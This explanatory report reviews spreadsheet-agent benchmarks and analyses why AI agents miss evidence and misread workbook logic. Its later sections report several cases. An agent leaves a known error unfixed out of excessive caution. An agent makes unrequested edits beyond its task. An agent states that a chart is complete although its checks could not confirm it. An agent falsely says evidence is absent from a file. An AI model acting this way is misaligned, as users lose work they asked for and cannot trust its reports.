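Both models tested in the app and in the one-script set-up did better in the app, where they could look at intermediate results and fix mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the app ran GPT 5.1 in its more powerful Pro mode, and the one-script set-up cut off the end of any workbook too big for the model. Still, it suggests that more steps don't always mean more failures. ChatGPT also split its work into more and smaller steps than Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked its work along the way, took longer, and passed more workflows.

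### The first thing to go wrong

*Finch* reviews the failed runs and identifies the main cause of each. The breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its app follows, with figures that appear to be rounded to the nearest 5%.

| First clear error | Share of failures | Typical form |
|---|---|---|
| Formula reasoning | 35% | The agent misses the business rule in existing formulas, or writes a wrong new one |
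| Retrieval | 25% | It takes figures from the wrong sheet, table, row or column |
| Code | 25% | Its script doesn't run, or doesn't fit the layout of the sheet |
| Misunderstanding | 10% | It overlooks context in the files and delivers the wrong thing |
| Rendering | 5% | It botches a chart or the formatting, or makes a new file when asked to edit the old one |

One example of a formula error involves a pricing sheet whose headers suggest daily exposure but whose formulas compute a payment schedule. Formula reasoning and retrieval errors together account for 60% of the failures, so the agent's first mistake was usually about what the workbook contained or how it worked.

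The reviewers stopped at the first clear error in each run. If an agent fetched the wrong row and later drew a bad chart, the run counts once, under retrieval. This makes errors that tend to come late, such as rendering errors, look rarer than they were. It is also impossible to test whether errors build up over a long workflow without knowing how many mistakes each run contained and which task each belonged to. The figures don't distinguish an agent that failed the first of four tasks from one that completed three correctly and failed the last.

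The automated marking gives another view of the failures. GPT-5-mini, the model judge, scored the two Claude agents on four points.

| Share of workflows | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.8% | 69.8% |
| Correct | 36.0% | 45.3% |
| Free of unrequested changes | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| Readable | 65.1% | 74.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored lower on correctness than on completeness, which suggests that they did not fail mostly by giving up partway. The difference between the two scores implies that at least a fifth of Sonnet's outputs and about a quarter of Opus's were complete but wrong. Such errors may be harder for a reader to notice than the gaps in an unfinished workbook. However, the judge gave all four scores at once, so its assessment of one criterion may have influenced its scores on the others.

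### Newer models

All the pass rates above are for models from late 2025. The tool-call study tested Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, but on only 20 workflows and without publishing a pass rate. The conference version of *Finch*, from July 2026, still has human grades only for GPT 5.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Scores on comparable tests have risen quickly since. In June 2026 the best model in *SpreadsheetBench 2* completed 34.89% of its tasks. By October the best score on the public leaderboard was 54.5%, according to *EvoSkill v2* (2026), a paper on agents that write reusable instructions for other agents. Some of that gain may come from better harnesses, since leaderboard entries don't have to use the plain one from the original test. On Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), in which agents build financial models, Claude Fable 5.1 led in October with 76.67%. Each test took it half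 an hour and cost $15.93 on average. This benchmark is a different test with its own marking, so that score can't be compared directly with GPT 5.1 Pro's 38.4%.

Newer agents would very likely pass more of the 172 workflows, but the improvement could come entirely from the shorter ones. A rerun would show whether success still drops at four tasks. Testing each task in the long workflows separately, with correct inputs, would be more informative. An agent that passed every task separately but failed the full workflow would be having trouble carrying work from one task to the next. If it still failed the web search, shortening the workflow would not have helped.

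## Why do agents miss evidence that is in the file?

In a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures on *Finch*, the first clear mistake was taking figures from the wrong sheet, table, row or column. An agent can also copy every figure correctly and still answer wrongly because it never looked at the sheet that held an exception. This happens easily because the facts needed to answer one question may be on several sheets, and some may not be in cells.

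### Where the evidence hides

Suppose the firm in the example has grown and its Debt sheet now lists a few hundred loans. The director asks: "Which loans can we repay early without a fee?" The answer might depend on all of these:

- A separate sheet named Terms holds the rule, which is that type B loans carry no fee after three years. The Debt sheet gives each loan's type but not the rule.
- The Debt sheet has two columns headed "Start" and "Start (rev.)". One gives the date of signing and the other the date of the last renewal, from which the bank counts the three years.
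- Somebody left a filter on, and it hides the loans in euros.
- A comment on one loan reads "fee waived until June", and a yellow fill marks terms that the bank hasn't confirmed.
- Somebody pasted a letter from the bank onto the sheet as a picture, and it exempts one more loan.

A colleague who uses a workbook every week knows its layout and quirks, but an agent has to discover them. Garre and colleagues classified the 70 requests in *GDP.xlsx* by what they require of the reader, and most combine about three requirements. In 41 requests the agent has to link sheets, and in 24 it has to choose between competing sources, such as confirmed figures and the projections next to them. One workbook has a summary total that omits a row, and another has a tab whose name gives the wrong year. In 21 requests the answer depends on layout, formatting, comments or drawn shapes. The people asking rarely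 say where to look, and 58 of the 70 requests never use the word "tab" or "sheet".

### What each way of loading a workbook loses

What evidence an agent can see depends on how it loads the file. For example, a Debt sheet might list a euro loan of 400 whose interest cell shows 28 and holds the formula `=E9*Assumptions!$B$2`. A filter hides the loan's row, the fill is yellow, and a comment about a waiver is attached to the loan.

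A script often loads a sheet as a data frame, a table in memory with named columns. The usual Python library for this, pandas, loads only the first sheet unless the script specifies others. The data frame contains the number 28 but not the formula, the comment or the fill. It includes the hidden row but doesn't mark it as hidden.

Converting the workbook to plain text has similar effects. *FinSheet-Bench* describes its own conversion in detail:

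1. A script reads the stored value of every cell, row by row, and ignores the formulas.
2. Where the workbook merges several cells into one, the text keeps the value in the top-left position and leaves the others blank. A fund's name that spanned ten rows now stands beside only one of them.
3. The script writes raw values, so $1.2M becomes 1200000.0.
4. It separates the values with commas and leaves out row numbers and column letters.
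5. It puts all the sheets into one text, each under a line with the sheet's name.

Converting a spreadsheet to text for an agent removes bold type, borders and colours, so a fund's heading or subtotal, which a person would recognise at a glance, looks like another row of data.

A cell-by-cell encoding like the one *Finch* used includes the formulas, so the agent can follow the reference to the Assumptions sheet, although it may still misread a formula it has found. The encoded text is much longer, though, and leaves out comments, colours and pictures unless the encoder adds them.

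Turning the sheet into an image has almost the opposite effect. The image shows the bank's letter and the colours of any rows the filter leaves in view. But formulas disappear, comments shrink to small markers, and the euro loan is missing along with its fill and comment. A large sheet also needs many images, and models can misread digits in dense tables.

Finally, an agent may print only the first few rows, or a tool may cut the text off at a fixed length. The agent may then not see a loan on row 300 or a sheet at the end of the workbook.

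| Evidence | Data frame | Cell-by-cell text with formulas | Image | First rows as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | kept | kept | kept, but easy to misread | only near the top |
| Formula | lost | kept | lost | usually lost |
| Comment | lost | lost unless added | usually lost | lost |
| Fill colour | lost | lost unless added | kept in visible rows | lost |
| Hidden row | kept, unmarked | kept, usually unmarked | lost | only near the top |
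| Pasted picture | lost | lost | kept | lost |

No single way of reading a spreadsheet keeps all its information, so an agent has to combine several. *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* (2026) proposes a system that first maps the headers, merged cells and sheets, then reads small regions as code output, images and formatted tables. But the agent still has to choose the regions. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), a project that trains spreadsheet agents, instructs its agent to "inspect small relevant ranges", but the agent must decide which ranges are relevant.

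### Searching for the right pieces

A system can cut a workbook into pieces and search them instead of reading it in order. In *From Rows to Reasoning*, Gulati, Sen and colleagues (2026) divided 30 synthetic workbooks into rows, columns, rectangular blocks and images. For each question, their system searched by keyword and by similarity of meaning, then gave the ten best matches to a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 74% of the 157 questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 52% when the system searched only rows, and to 18% when it searched only columns. With keyword search alone, accuracy was 42%. On the 23 questions that depended on an image, it was 65%.

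Gulati and colleagues compared the search with a method that compresses every sheet and puts them all in one prompt, which reached at most 24% with any model. The gap between the two methods probably exaggerates the benefit of searching, because the compression method was designed for single sheets and Gulati and colleagues adapted it to several themselves. Even on the smallest workbooks, it scored only about 20% with the better models. On a test with one sheet per question, where the compression method received the correct sheet in advance, it beat the search by 91% to 84% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

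Size was not the main difficulty for the search system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93% on workbooks with fewer than 5,000 rows, 66% on those with 5,000 to 20,000, and 67% on larger ones. Gulati and colleagues attribute the middle group's low score to workbooks with several similar sections, which the search mixed up. Most of the largest files were long, repetitive logs.

Searching by pieces also makes it easy to miss links between sheets. In the loan example, a search for "repay early without a fee" might find a matching row on the Debt sheet but not the rule on the Terms sheet. *Sheet As Token* (2026) warns that a system can find fragments that each look relevant but miss the set of sheets that together answer the question, and proposes searching for whole sheets instead. A search limited to ten pieces may also return too little to identify every affected loan.

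### From lookups to calculations

*FinSheet-Bench* (March 2026) puts the text of a whole workbook into the prompt and asks one question about it, so the model does not have to search the file. The benchmark has 24 files: eight originals, with invented data in layouts modelled on real private equity portfolios, and two variants of each. Ten model configurations each answered about 500 questions without being able to run code. The table gives the combined accuracy of the three best: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking.

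| Kind of question | Example | Best three | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Has the fund sold this company? | 93.6% | 89.1% |
| List | Which companies are in the newest fund? | 93.3% | 85.5% |
| Filter | Which funds have unsold investments? | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| Sort | Order all companies by earnings at purchase | 79.2% | 37.5% |
| Aggregate | What is the average purchase value per fund? | 76.2% | 53.7% |
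| Count | How many unsold investments does each fund have? | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Complex aggregate | What is the median debt ratio for all funds? | 33.3% | 19.6% |

Arithmetic accounts for some of this drop. An agent that can run code would calculate the exact median if it had the right rows, so the 33.3% is a poor guide to how such an agent would perform. The counting result is more worrying because counting needs almost no arithmetic, but the model has to find every row and know where each fund begins and ends. An agent that gets those boundaries wrong will count the wrong rows even if it uses code.

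The automatic check may also count incomplete answers as correct. One stage accepts a list that overlaps at least 75% with the correct one, so an answer with nine of twelve companies could pass. That stage also ignores order, which makes the score for sorting hard to trust.

Accuracy was lower on longer files. The best three models averaged 91% on a file of 13,000 characters and 64% on the longest, which had 108,000. Across all the files, each additional 1,000 characters was associated with a 0.23 percentage point drop in accuracy, but length accounted for only 30% of the variation. Longer files also had more funds and more complicated layouts.

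Layout can matter a great deal even when length barely changes. Two variants of one portfolio each had about 59 companies in five funds, but the ten configurations averaged 86.2% on one and 55.2% on the other. Both variants had lost their column of fund names, so that loss, which *FinSheet-Bench* suggests hurt results on the worse variant, can't fully explain the gap. The better variant also had a row of averages under each fund, which may have helped the models see where one fund ended and may have contained the answers to some questions.

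### An hour with the whole file

*GDP.xlsx* (November 2026) gives agents far more freedom. Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI asked professionals in 13 fields to write requests as they would to a colleague, choosing work that earlier models had got wrong. Each of the 70 requests comes with one file. Of these files, 58 are Excel workbooks and 12 are CSV files, and together they hold 2.18 million filled cells. The agent answers in text, so the test measures whether it understood the file, not whether it can edit one.

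The agent gets Python, LibreOffice and software that reads text in images. Models that can process images may also view them directly. The agent has no web access and is limited to 200 turns and 60 minutes. Each configuration attempts every task five times, and a model judge that can open the file checks each answer against that task's criteria, which total 791 across all tasks. An attempt that runs out of turns counts as a failure, but one that runs out of time is excluded, which may inflate the scores of agents that search slowly.

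Gemini 4 Argon had the highest strict pass rate, 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 29.1%. None of the other 17 configurations exceeded 25%, and the median was 19.3%. With only 70 tasks, the leader's score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in *FinSheet-Bench* with 82.4% but passed only about 10% of attempts in *GDP.xlsx*, where each request has about eleven criteria. The two scores are more consistent than they look, because a model that answered eleven independent questions with 82.4% accuracy would get all of them right only 12% of the time. This comparison is rough, since the criteria aren't independent and the tasks differ.

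The median file has about 3,600 filled cells, or 36,000 tokens at ten tokens per cell. That fits easily in a current model's context window, so a lack of space doesn't explain why agents fail on files of that size. Garre and colleagues examined four failed attempts, and in each one the answer left out evidence that was in the file. They chose the four as illustrations of how agents miss evidence, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

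### Six tenancies out of nine

In one task, a property professional wants a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks", where a break is a right to end a lease early. Nine tenancies belong in the table. Six have a rent discount that is ending, and the other three qualify only because the tenant has a break, recorded in a sheet named BreakClauses. The language model Muse Spark 1.3 listed the first six and left out the other three.

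Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct items that the answer lists:

precision = 6/6 = 100%

recall = 6/9 = 67%

Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 80% here. Checking all six rows against the workbook would reveal no errors, but a landlord who relied on the table would overlook three tenants who may be able to leave. *GDP.xlsx* therefore has separate criteria for completeness, which this answer failed, and for extra items. 39 of its 70 tasks use both.

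The agent probably overlooked the second condition in the request, and so missed all three tenancies that met only that condition. Three random misses out of nine would fall on exactly those three one time in 84, so independent slips are a much less likely explanation. Taking more care over the rows it had already found would not have helped.

A filter hid one of the three missing tenancies, but it can't explain why the other two were missed. It might not even explain the first, because a data frame would have included the hidden row.

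GPT 6 Astra made a similar mistake within a single data dictionary, a list that explains the codes on a set of medical forms. Its task was to find the codes that identify "patients who have not left their home in over four weeks" or have arthritis. Eight codes covered the first group, but the model gave only three, all of them correct. Several of the missing codes were flags for "housebound" patients. That word does not appear in the request, so a keyword search for the request's wording could have missed them.

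### A pasted diagram and a false "not there"

In the equipment task, the file has about 16,000 filled cells, and the user wants the number and location of a cabinet for direct-current auxiliary power. The number should start with +MDY. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered +MDY80UC001, which looks well supported because that cabinet exists and a sheet of signals connects it with auxiliary power. The correct cabinet is +MDY50UC017, but its label appears only in a diagram pasted onto Sheet1, so a search of the cells could not have found it. The agent also had little reason to look further, because it had already found a plausible cabinet with the right prefix.

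In the fourth failure, two products looked equally ready on the main sheet of a certification tracker. Both had a certification pending, which was acceptable only if a particular party was handling it. GPT 6 Astra recommended both products and stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling the certifications. Another sheet listed who was handling each one and showed that only one product was cleared.

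A false statement that evidence isn't in the file could do more harm than an omission, because it discourages the reader from looking. An agent can show that evidence is in the file by pointing to one cell, but it has to have looked everywhere the evidence could be to support a claim that it isn't there.

### When is a search complete?

An agent that has found six tenancies gets no signal that three more exist. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in web research, where an agent must tell whether an item doesn't exist or just hasn't been found yet. Some agents stopped too early, while others added doubtful items to try to cover everything. Gemini Deep Research Agent, the best of those tested, had an F1 score of 82% but returned exactly the right answer only 66% of the time. The models date from 2025, but the problem persists. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong,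 2026) tested 20 web agents on filling in tables about Korean subjects, and neither more searching nor more spending closed the gap between finding the items and completing their rows.

A workbook is easier to search than the web in one respect, because it is finite. A few lines of Python can list every sheet, comment, filter and embedded image. The median file in *GDP.xlsx* has four sheets. Garre and colleagues suggest that agents make such a list before answering, then compare the answer with each condition in the request and scan for every entry that fits. They don't report testing this procedure.

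The four failures suggest that the list alone would solve only part of the problem. It would have revealed the pasted diagram, if the agent then opened it, and might have led to the sheet with the certifications. It would also have included the name BreakClauses, but agents usually list the sheets at the start anyway, so Muse Spark 1.3 may have seen that name and ignored it. Comparing the answer with both conditions looks more useful in that task. The list would not have helped with the medical codes, because the missing codes were in the same dictionary as the ones the agent found. The agent needed to read each entry and judge what it meant.

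Reading a large spreadsheet one value at a time is expensive. *FinSheet-Bench* considers asking a model separately for each value in a table of 100 companies and 15 columns, since the best models rarely fail at simple lookups. That would take about 1,500 calls and 30 million tokens, and cost roughly $100 per workbook. The system would also need to know beforehand which companies and funds exist, and even the top models counted the funds correctly only 83% of the time.

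Searching more widely also brings in more items that don't belong. A list of every break in the rent workbook could include some that the tenant can no longer use, and the agent would fail the task with a single wrong row. In 14 of the 70 requests, the agent has to recognise that a figure in the request is wrong or that part of the request can't be answered from the file. In the medical forms, for example, the form that patients fill in at the start has no field for arthritis, and the agent has to point this out. An agent told to keep searching until it found a code might have supplied one from another form.

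## Why do agents misread the logic of a workbook they inherit?

An agent can find every relevant cell in a workbook and still misunderstand what the numbers mean. *Finch* gives an example from a sheet for pricing natural gas. The column heading "IF NGPL MidContinent index (@ Baker)" names a regional gas price and seems to introduce a daily exposure, the money at risk per day. But according to *Finch*, the column's formula, `25 * V21 + C41 * C22`, encodes a 55-day payment timing.

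The 55 days make sense if C41 holds the number of days in a month, 30. American gas buyers commonly pay for a month's gas around the 25th of the following month. By then they owe for 30 days of the old month and 25 days of the new one. If the gas is worth $10,000 a day, the column shows $550,000. An agent that trusted the heading would report $550,000 of exposure per day, or $16.5 million per month if it then multiplied by 30.

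### Tracing a formula backwards

In Excel, a person can select a cell and choose Trace Precedents, which draws arrows from the cells that its formula uses. An agent working by script can do the same by reading one formula after another. For the pricing sheet, it might go like this:

1. The agent reads the formula instead of the displayed value and notes the three cells it uses.
2. It opens those cells and the labels beside them. Suppose V21 and C22 hold dollars per day and C41 holds a number of days.
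3. It works out the unit of the result. Days multiplied by dollars per day give dollars, so the column can't be a daily figure.
4. It adds the days, 25 and 30, and gets 55.
5. If any of the three cells contains a formula, it traces that one too, until it reaches typed values.
6. It then traces forwards, to check that the cells using this column treat it as a total.

The 25 is the hardest part to interpret because somebody typed it directly into the formula, where it has no label. To understand it, the agent may have to check a contract or know how the gas trade works.

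*Finch* reports that models usually focus on displayed values and make too little use of formulas. That judgement comes from people reading failed runs, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. But it fits the breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, where the first error was most often in formula reasoning.

Tracing takes longer when intermediate calculations are scattered. Even in the firm's small workbook, profit before tax for 2029 depends on nine cells on three other sheets. In *Finch*, 92.4% of workflows involve several sheets, and many labels differ by only a word, such as adjusted and unadjusted versions of the same figure. Copied formulas reduce the work, because once an agent has understood one year, it only needs to check that the other years follow the same pattern.

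### Questions the displayed numbers can't answer

*BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 131 finance workbook tasks, consisting of 39 questions, 82 edits and 10 workbooks to build from scratch. The leading closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, answered between 34.7% and 50.0% of the questions correctly, compared with about 80% for the best models in *FinSheet-Bench*. Kundurthy and colleagues attribute the difference to harder questions, many of which require the agent to change assumptions, recalculate the workbook and interpret the result.

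One question concerns a company that borrows against its stock of crude oil. For week 20, the workbook shows a stock worth $147 million, an advance rate of 85% (the share of the stock's value that the lender will lend) and a maximum loan of $125.0 million. The user asks what the maximum would be if the oil price rose by 10%, the advance rate fell by ten percentage points, and the grace period and the payout period were both half as long. The displayed numbers suggest

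147 × 1.10 × 0.75 = 121.3

but the correct answer is 113.0. The missing 8.3 presumably comes from the two periods, whose effect on the loan appears only in the formulas. An agent that changed all four inputs in the workbook and recalculated would get 113.0 even if it never worked out how the periods affect the loan. An agent that did the sum itself would get a plausible wrong answer.

Edits can go wrong in the same way. In one task, the agent adds a debt schedule to a workbook for a company takeover. The interest on one loan is 5.42% plus SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in dollars. The loan also has a floor, so that if SOFR drops below 0.50%, the lender calculates the interest as if it were 0.50%. The right formula therefore adds 5.42% to whichever is larger, SOFR or the floor. An agent that overlooked the floor would usually get the same answer:

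| SOFR | Interest rate with the floor | Interest rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50% | 8.92% | 8.92% |
| 2.50% (the workbook's assumption) | 7.92% | 7.92% |
| 0.25% | 5.92% | 5.67% |

In one test on the grading list for this task, the judge raises SOFR from 2.5% to 3.5% and checks the new interest expense. This would expose a hardcoded interest rate but not a missing floor, because formulas with and without a floor respond to the increase in the same way. The judge checks for the floor under a separate criterion, which covers how the formula computes the rate.

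An analyst would need at least 45 minutes for each edit. Across the whole benchmark, even the best models earned less than half the available marks on average, and they did particularly badly when the judge changed an input. These marks include partial credit, so the models got fewer than half the tasks entirely right. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the 3,225 grading criteria, and finance experts corrected them. The grades from the model judge that applies them closely matched the experts' consensus.

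### Taking correct workbooks apart

Kundurthy and colleagues give credit for each part of a task that an agent gets right. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026) asks whether the finished workbook is right in every cell. A team of 20 finance professionals started from public filings and financial data and built complete, correct workbooks. They then turned each one into a task:

- For financial modeling tasks, they emptied blocks of cells on several sheets and asked the agent to complete them.
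- Template tasks are similar but usually involve a single sheet.
- For debugging tasks, they planted one or more errors and asked the agent to find and repair them.
- For visualization tasks, they described a chart for the agent to make.

Two other professionals then tried to solve each task using only the instruction and the input file, and the team compared their solutions with the original workbook. The team began with about 400 tasks and kept 321. It had to repair 96 of those, about three in ten, because experienced people found something faulty or unclear in the first version. The work took more than 1,500 hours, including about 500 on debugging.

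Each agent had 50 turns. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, did as follows:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Average sheets | Average cells to change | Cells right | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial modeling | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| Template | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Visualization | 24 | 1.7 | 88.3 | not scored | 62.50% |
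| All | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 | 77.20% | 34.89% |

Charts are graded less strictly. According to *SpreadsheetBench*, the benchmark's website by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, a model judge compares each chart with a list of criteria and counts it as correct if it scores above 70%. Excluding the chart tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97 of 297 tasks, or 32.7%. *SpreadsheetBench* also classifies 97 of the tasks as synthetic and the other 224 as real-world. The model did much better on the template tasks than on the larger workbooks, and the synthetic tasks are probably these templates, since there are also exactly 97 of them.

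GPT-5.2 completed 26.79% of all tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.68%, while the five open models completed between 7% and 17%. The ranking is less certain than these figures suggest, because the three closed models completed 34, 33 and 31 of the 100 financial modeling tasks, and a score of 34 has a standard error of almost five. Claude Opus 4.6's overall lead comes mostly from the templates.

### One wrong decision, many wrong cells

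The 34 perfect financial modeling workbooks show that Claude Opus 4.6's errors cluster. If each of 1,164 cells had an independent 89.69% chance of being correct, a workbook would be perfect only about once in 10<sup>55</sup> attempts.

Cells that share logic are right or wrong together. If an agent copies one interest formula across ten years and the formula refers to the wrong row, all ten cells are wrong. The agent therefore makes far fewer separate decisions than there are cells.

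The two scores give a rough idea of how many independent decisions a task involves. Ten decisions, each with an 89.69% chance of being right, would all be right about 34% of the time. For debugging, three decisions at 50.38% would all be right about 13% of the time, close to the actual 12%. The real numbers of decisions are probably higher, because some workbooks are easier than others, which raises the share of perfect results. But ten is similar to the number of separate jobs in the modeling tasks that *SpreadsheetBench 2* describes.

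One of those tasks had eight jobs on a workbook for Procter & Gamble. Claude Opus 4.6 used the wrong definition of the debt-to-equity ratio in one job and got 88.24% of the cells right, close to the 87.5% that seven correct jobs out of eight would give.

Clustering also affects whether a reviewer finds the mistakes. The 34 perfect workbooks raise the average, so the 66 that failed must have had about 84% of their target cells right on average. A reviewer who checked five random target cells in one of these failed workbooks would have a 43% chance of finding no mistake. Checking one cell from each group of copied formulas would be better.

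### Repairing a fault that nobody has described

In a modeling task, the cells to complete are empty, and the instruction usually specifies the rows. In a debugging task, the cells are already filled, and the agent knows neither where the fault is nor what kind it is. One instruction reads "audit and fix this file thoroughly" and lists possible problems, from broken references to inconsistent names. The agent may have to search dozens of sheets without knowing when it has found the last fault. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, the weakest model in the test, both spent more than 60% of their debugging work on inspection.

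There are ten types of planted error. The examples below show how each might look in the firm's workbook, and the last two columns give the share of affected cells that two models repaired.

| Type | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting | A three-year total also includes a subtotal | 40.3% | 56.6% |
| Embedded hardcode | The 20% profit margin is typed inside a formula | 39.5% | 31.3% |
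| Error value | Somebody deleted the interest row, so profit shows #REF! | 18.4% | 22.3% |
| Inconsistent colour | Typed inputs are blue, except for the interest rate | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| Wrong average | The average for three years covers only two | 27.3% | 37.7% |
| Wrong cross-sheet reference | Profit subtracts the loan instead of the interest | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| Wrong lookup | A search for 2028 returns the figure for 2029 | 57.6% | 48.3% |
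| Wrong sign | Profit adds interest instead of subtracting it | 86.6% | 20.3% |
| Relative or absolute reference | The growth rate has lost its dollar signs, so the copied formula for 2028 refers to an empty cell | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| Unit mismatch | The loan is in dollars and everything else in thousands | 45.0% | 31.9% |

The 100 tasks are spread over ten types, so each percentage is based on few workbooks, and the differences between the two models may not mean much. But both models did worst or nearly worst on error values, which is surprising because Excel displays them openly.

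An agent can misread a broken workbook because an error spreads from the cell where it began to every formula that depends on that cell. In one example, a table of investment returns has about fifty cells showing #REF!, and the agent has to trace them back to the first broken cell. The original address may be missing from that cell's formula, since Excel replaces a deleted reference with #REF!. The agent then has to work out what the formula used to refer to, perhaps from a similar formula in the next column.

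An agent may find a fault and still not repair it. In a 13-sheet workbook for the car repair chain Monro, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified three cases of double counting. In one, the balance sheet listed the same lease debt under both short-term and long-term liabilities. The agent repaired the other two but left this one, reasoning that it should start with the clear cases and leave patterns that might be deliberate. It got 89.74% of the cells right, but one figure came to 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14, 15% too high.

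Another workbook, for the software company Atlassian, had errors in its font colours. Blue was meant to mark typed inputs, black formulas, and green links to other sheets. Such colours are also hidden logic, because colleagues use them to see which numbers they can safely change. Claude Opus 4.6 understood the convention but decided to correct only clear violations, and it skipped the cells that needed recolouring. It made 13 other changes, mostly to formulas, and changed −0.3 to 0.3 in a cell that only needed a blue font. None of the target cells was correct in the end.

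*SpreadsheetBench 2* treats the first case as excessive caution and the second as a failure to keep to the task. The instructions may have contributed to both. They tell every agent in the test to avoid changing cells that already contain values unless explicitly told to, but almost any repair changes such a cell. The scoring rule also gives agents good reason to hesitate, since one needless change to a correct value fails the whole task. An agent that suspects a cell is wrong has to decide whether the previous owner made a mistake or a deliberate choice, and the workbook may not contain enough information to tell.

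### Textbook formulas in the wrong rows

The lowest-scoring modeling case is a bank's workbook. Claude Opus 4.6 had to fill in 73 empty cells in six groups. They included a check that the balance sheet balances, the book value per share, and deposits as a share of the country's GDP.

The agent knew what the financial terms meant. It reasoned that book value per share is total equity divided by the number of shares, and wrote a formula dividing row 26 by row 32. But it took its definitions from general knowledge and didn't check how the workbook computed similar figures. The rows and columns in its formulas didn't match the workbook's layout, and only three of the 73 cells (4.1%) were right.

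An agent can apply a correct definition to the firm's workbook and still get a wrong result. Profit before tax is operating profit minus interest. Suppose the workbook's builder stored interest as a negative number, as many accountants do. The existing formula for 2027 would then be `=Forecast!C3+Debt!C3`, with a plus sign. An agent that added 2030 using the textbook definition would subtract −35 from 243.1 and report a profit of 278.1 instead of 208.1. If it had read the formula for any earlier year, it would have seen the plus sign.

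In the bank's workbook, the agent also broke formulas in cells it hadn't edited. Excel treats an empty cell as zero in a sum, and some formulas relied on certain cells staying empty. After the agent filled those cells, a formula that should have returned 0.0236 returned the error #VALUE! instead. The agent could have found the dependent formulas by tracing forwards from each empty cell before filling it.

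Copying the neighbouring formula isn't always safe either. In the Procter & Gamble workbook, the row next to the debt-to-equity ratio held a similar ratio that counted both short-term and long-term borrowing as debt. The agent did the same for debt-to-equity, but the reference solution counted only long-term borrowing, so the agent's figure for one period was 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. *SpreadsheetBench 2* calls the narrower definition conventional, but many analysts include short-term borrowing, so the agent's choice was defensible unless the workbook specified the definition elsewhere. The agent had nobody to ask which definition the firm uses.

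*SpreadsheetBench 2* names two main causes of Claude Opus 4.6's failures. The agent either inspected the workbook too little before editing, or knew what to do but applied it to the wrong cells. The other categories are misunderstanding the task, running out of turns, producing a faulty format or file, and a catch-all for other failures. The researchers derived the six categories from a sample of failed runs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then sorted the runs into them.

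The two main causes are hard to separate. The researchers list the bank's workbook under both, although each failure is supposed to have one main cause. They class the debt-to-equity error as a wrong choice of cells, but it could equally be said that the agent inspected the workbook too little to know which debt to count. In both workbooks, the agent wrote a formula before working out what the existing formulas meant.

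### Fewer steps, and more that work

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, took fewer steps on average than MiniMax M2.5, the worst, in all four kinds of task, and a larger share of its steps ran without a crash or a failed tool call. It also spent a larger share of its work on inspection in every kind of task except debugging. *SpreadsheetBench 2* concludes that Claude's advantage comes from more reliable steps, not from a larger budget of turns. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the reliable steps contributed.

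A step that runs without an error can still be wrong. The script that filled the bank's workbook ran, and it put wrong formulas in 70 cells. The figures on recovery suggest that such silent mistakes matter more than crashes. *SpreadsheetBench 2* looks separately at tasks in which the agent met at least one error during its work, such as a crashed script:

| Model and kind of task | Passed, all tasks | Passed, tasks with an error on the way |
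|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, template | 7.22% | 7% |
| MiniMax M2.5, financial modeling | 8% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.5, debugging | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, financial modeling | 34% | 45% |

In the template tasks where MiniMax M2.5 met an error, it fixed at least one error in 72% of them but passed only 7%. *SpreadsheetBench 2* infers that by the time the model fixed these errors, the rest of its solution was too far off track. But the model passed about the same share of all template tasks, so meeting an error made little difference to its chances of passing. Claude Opus 4.6 did better on the modeling tasks where it met an error, though the number of tasks is small. An agent learns that something is wrong when a script crashes, but it gets no such warning when it divides by the wrong row.

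Checking helps only if the agent accepts the result. In one visualization task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to build a type of column chart that its code library doesn't directly support. It checked the file three times without being able to confirm that the chart was complete, but still stated that all four data series were present. The columns overlapped, the title and some of the values were wrong, and the chart met 3 of its 23 criteria.

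### Scores of later models

Kimi (2026) published *SpreadsheetBench 2* scores for six newer models in July, when it launched its open model Kimi K3:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 34.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.1% |

None of them beat the 34.89% that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached in March. But Kimi ran the models in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex instead of the benchmark's own harness, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The open models did improve despite the change. In the original test, GLM-5 had scored 17.14% and Kimi K2.5 14.64%.

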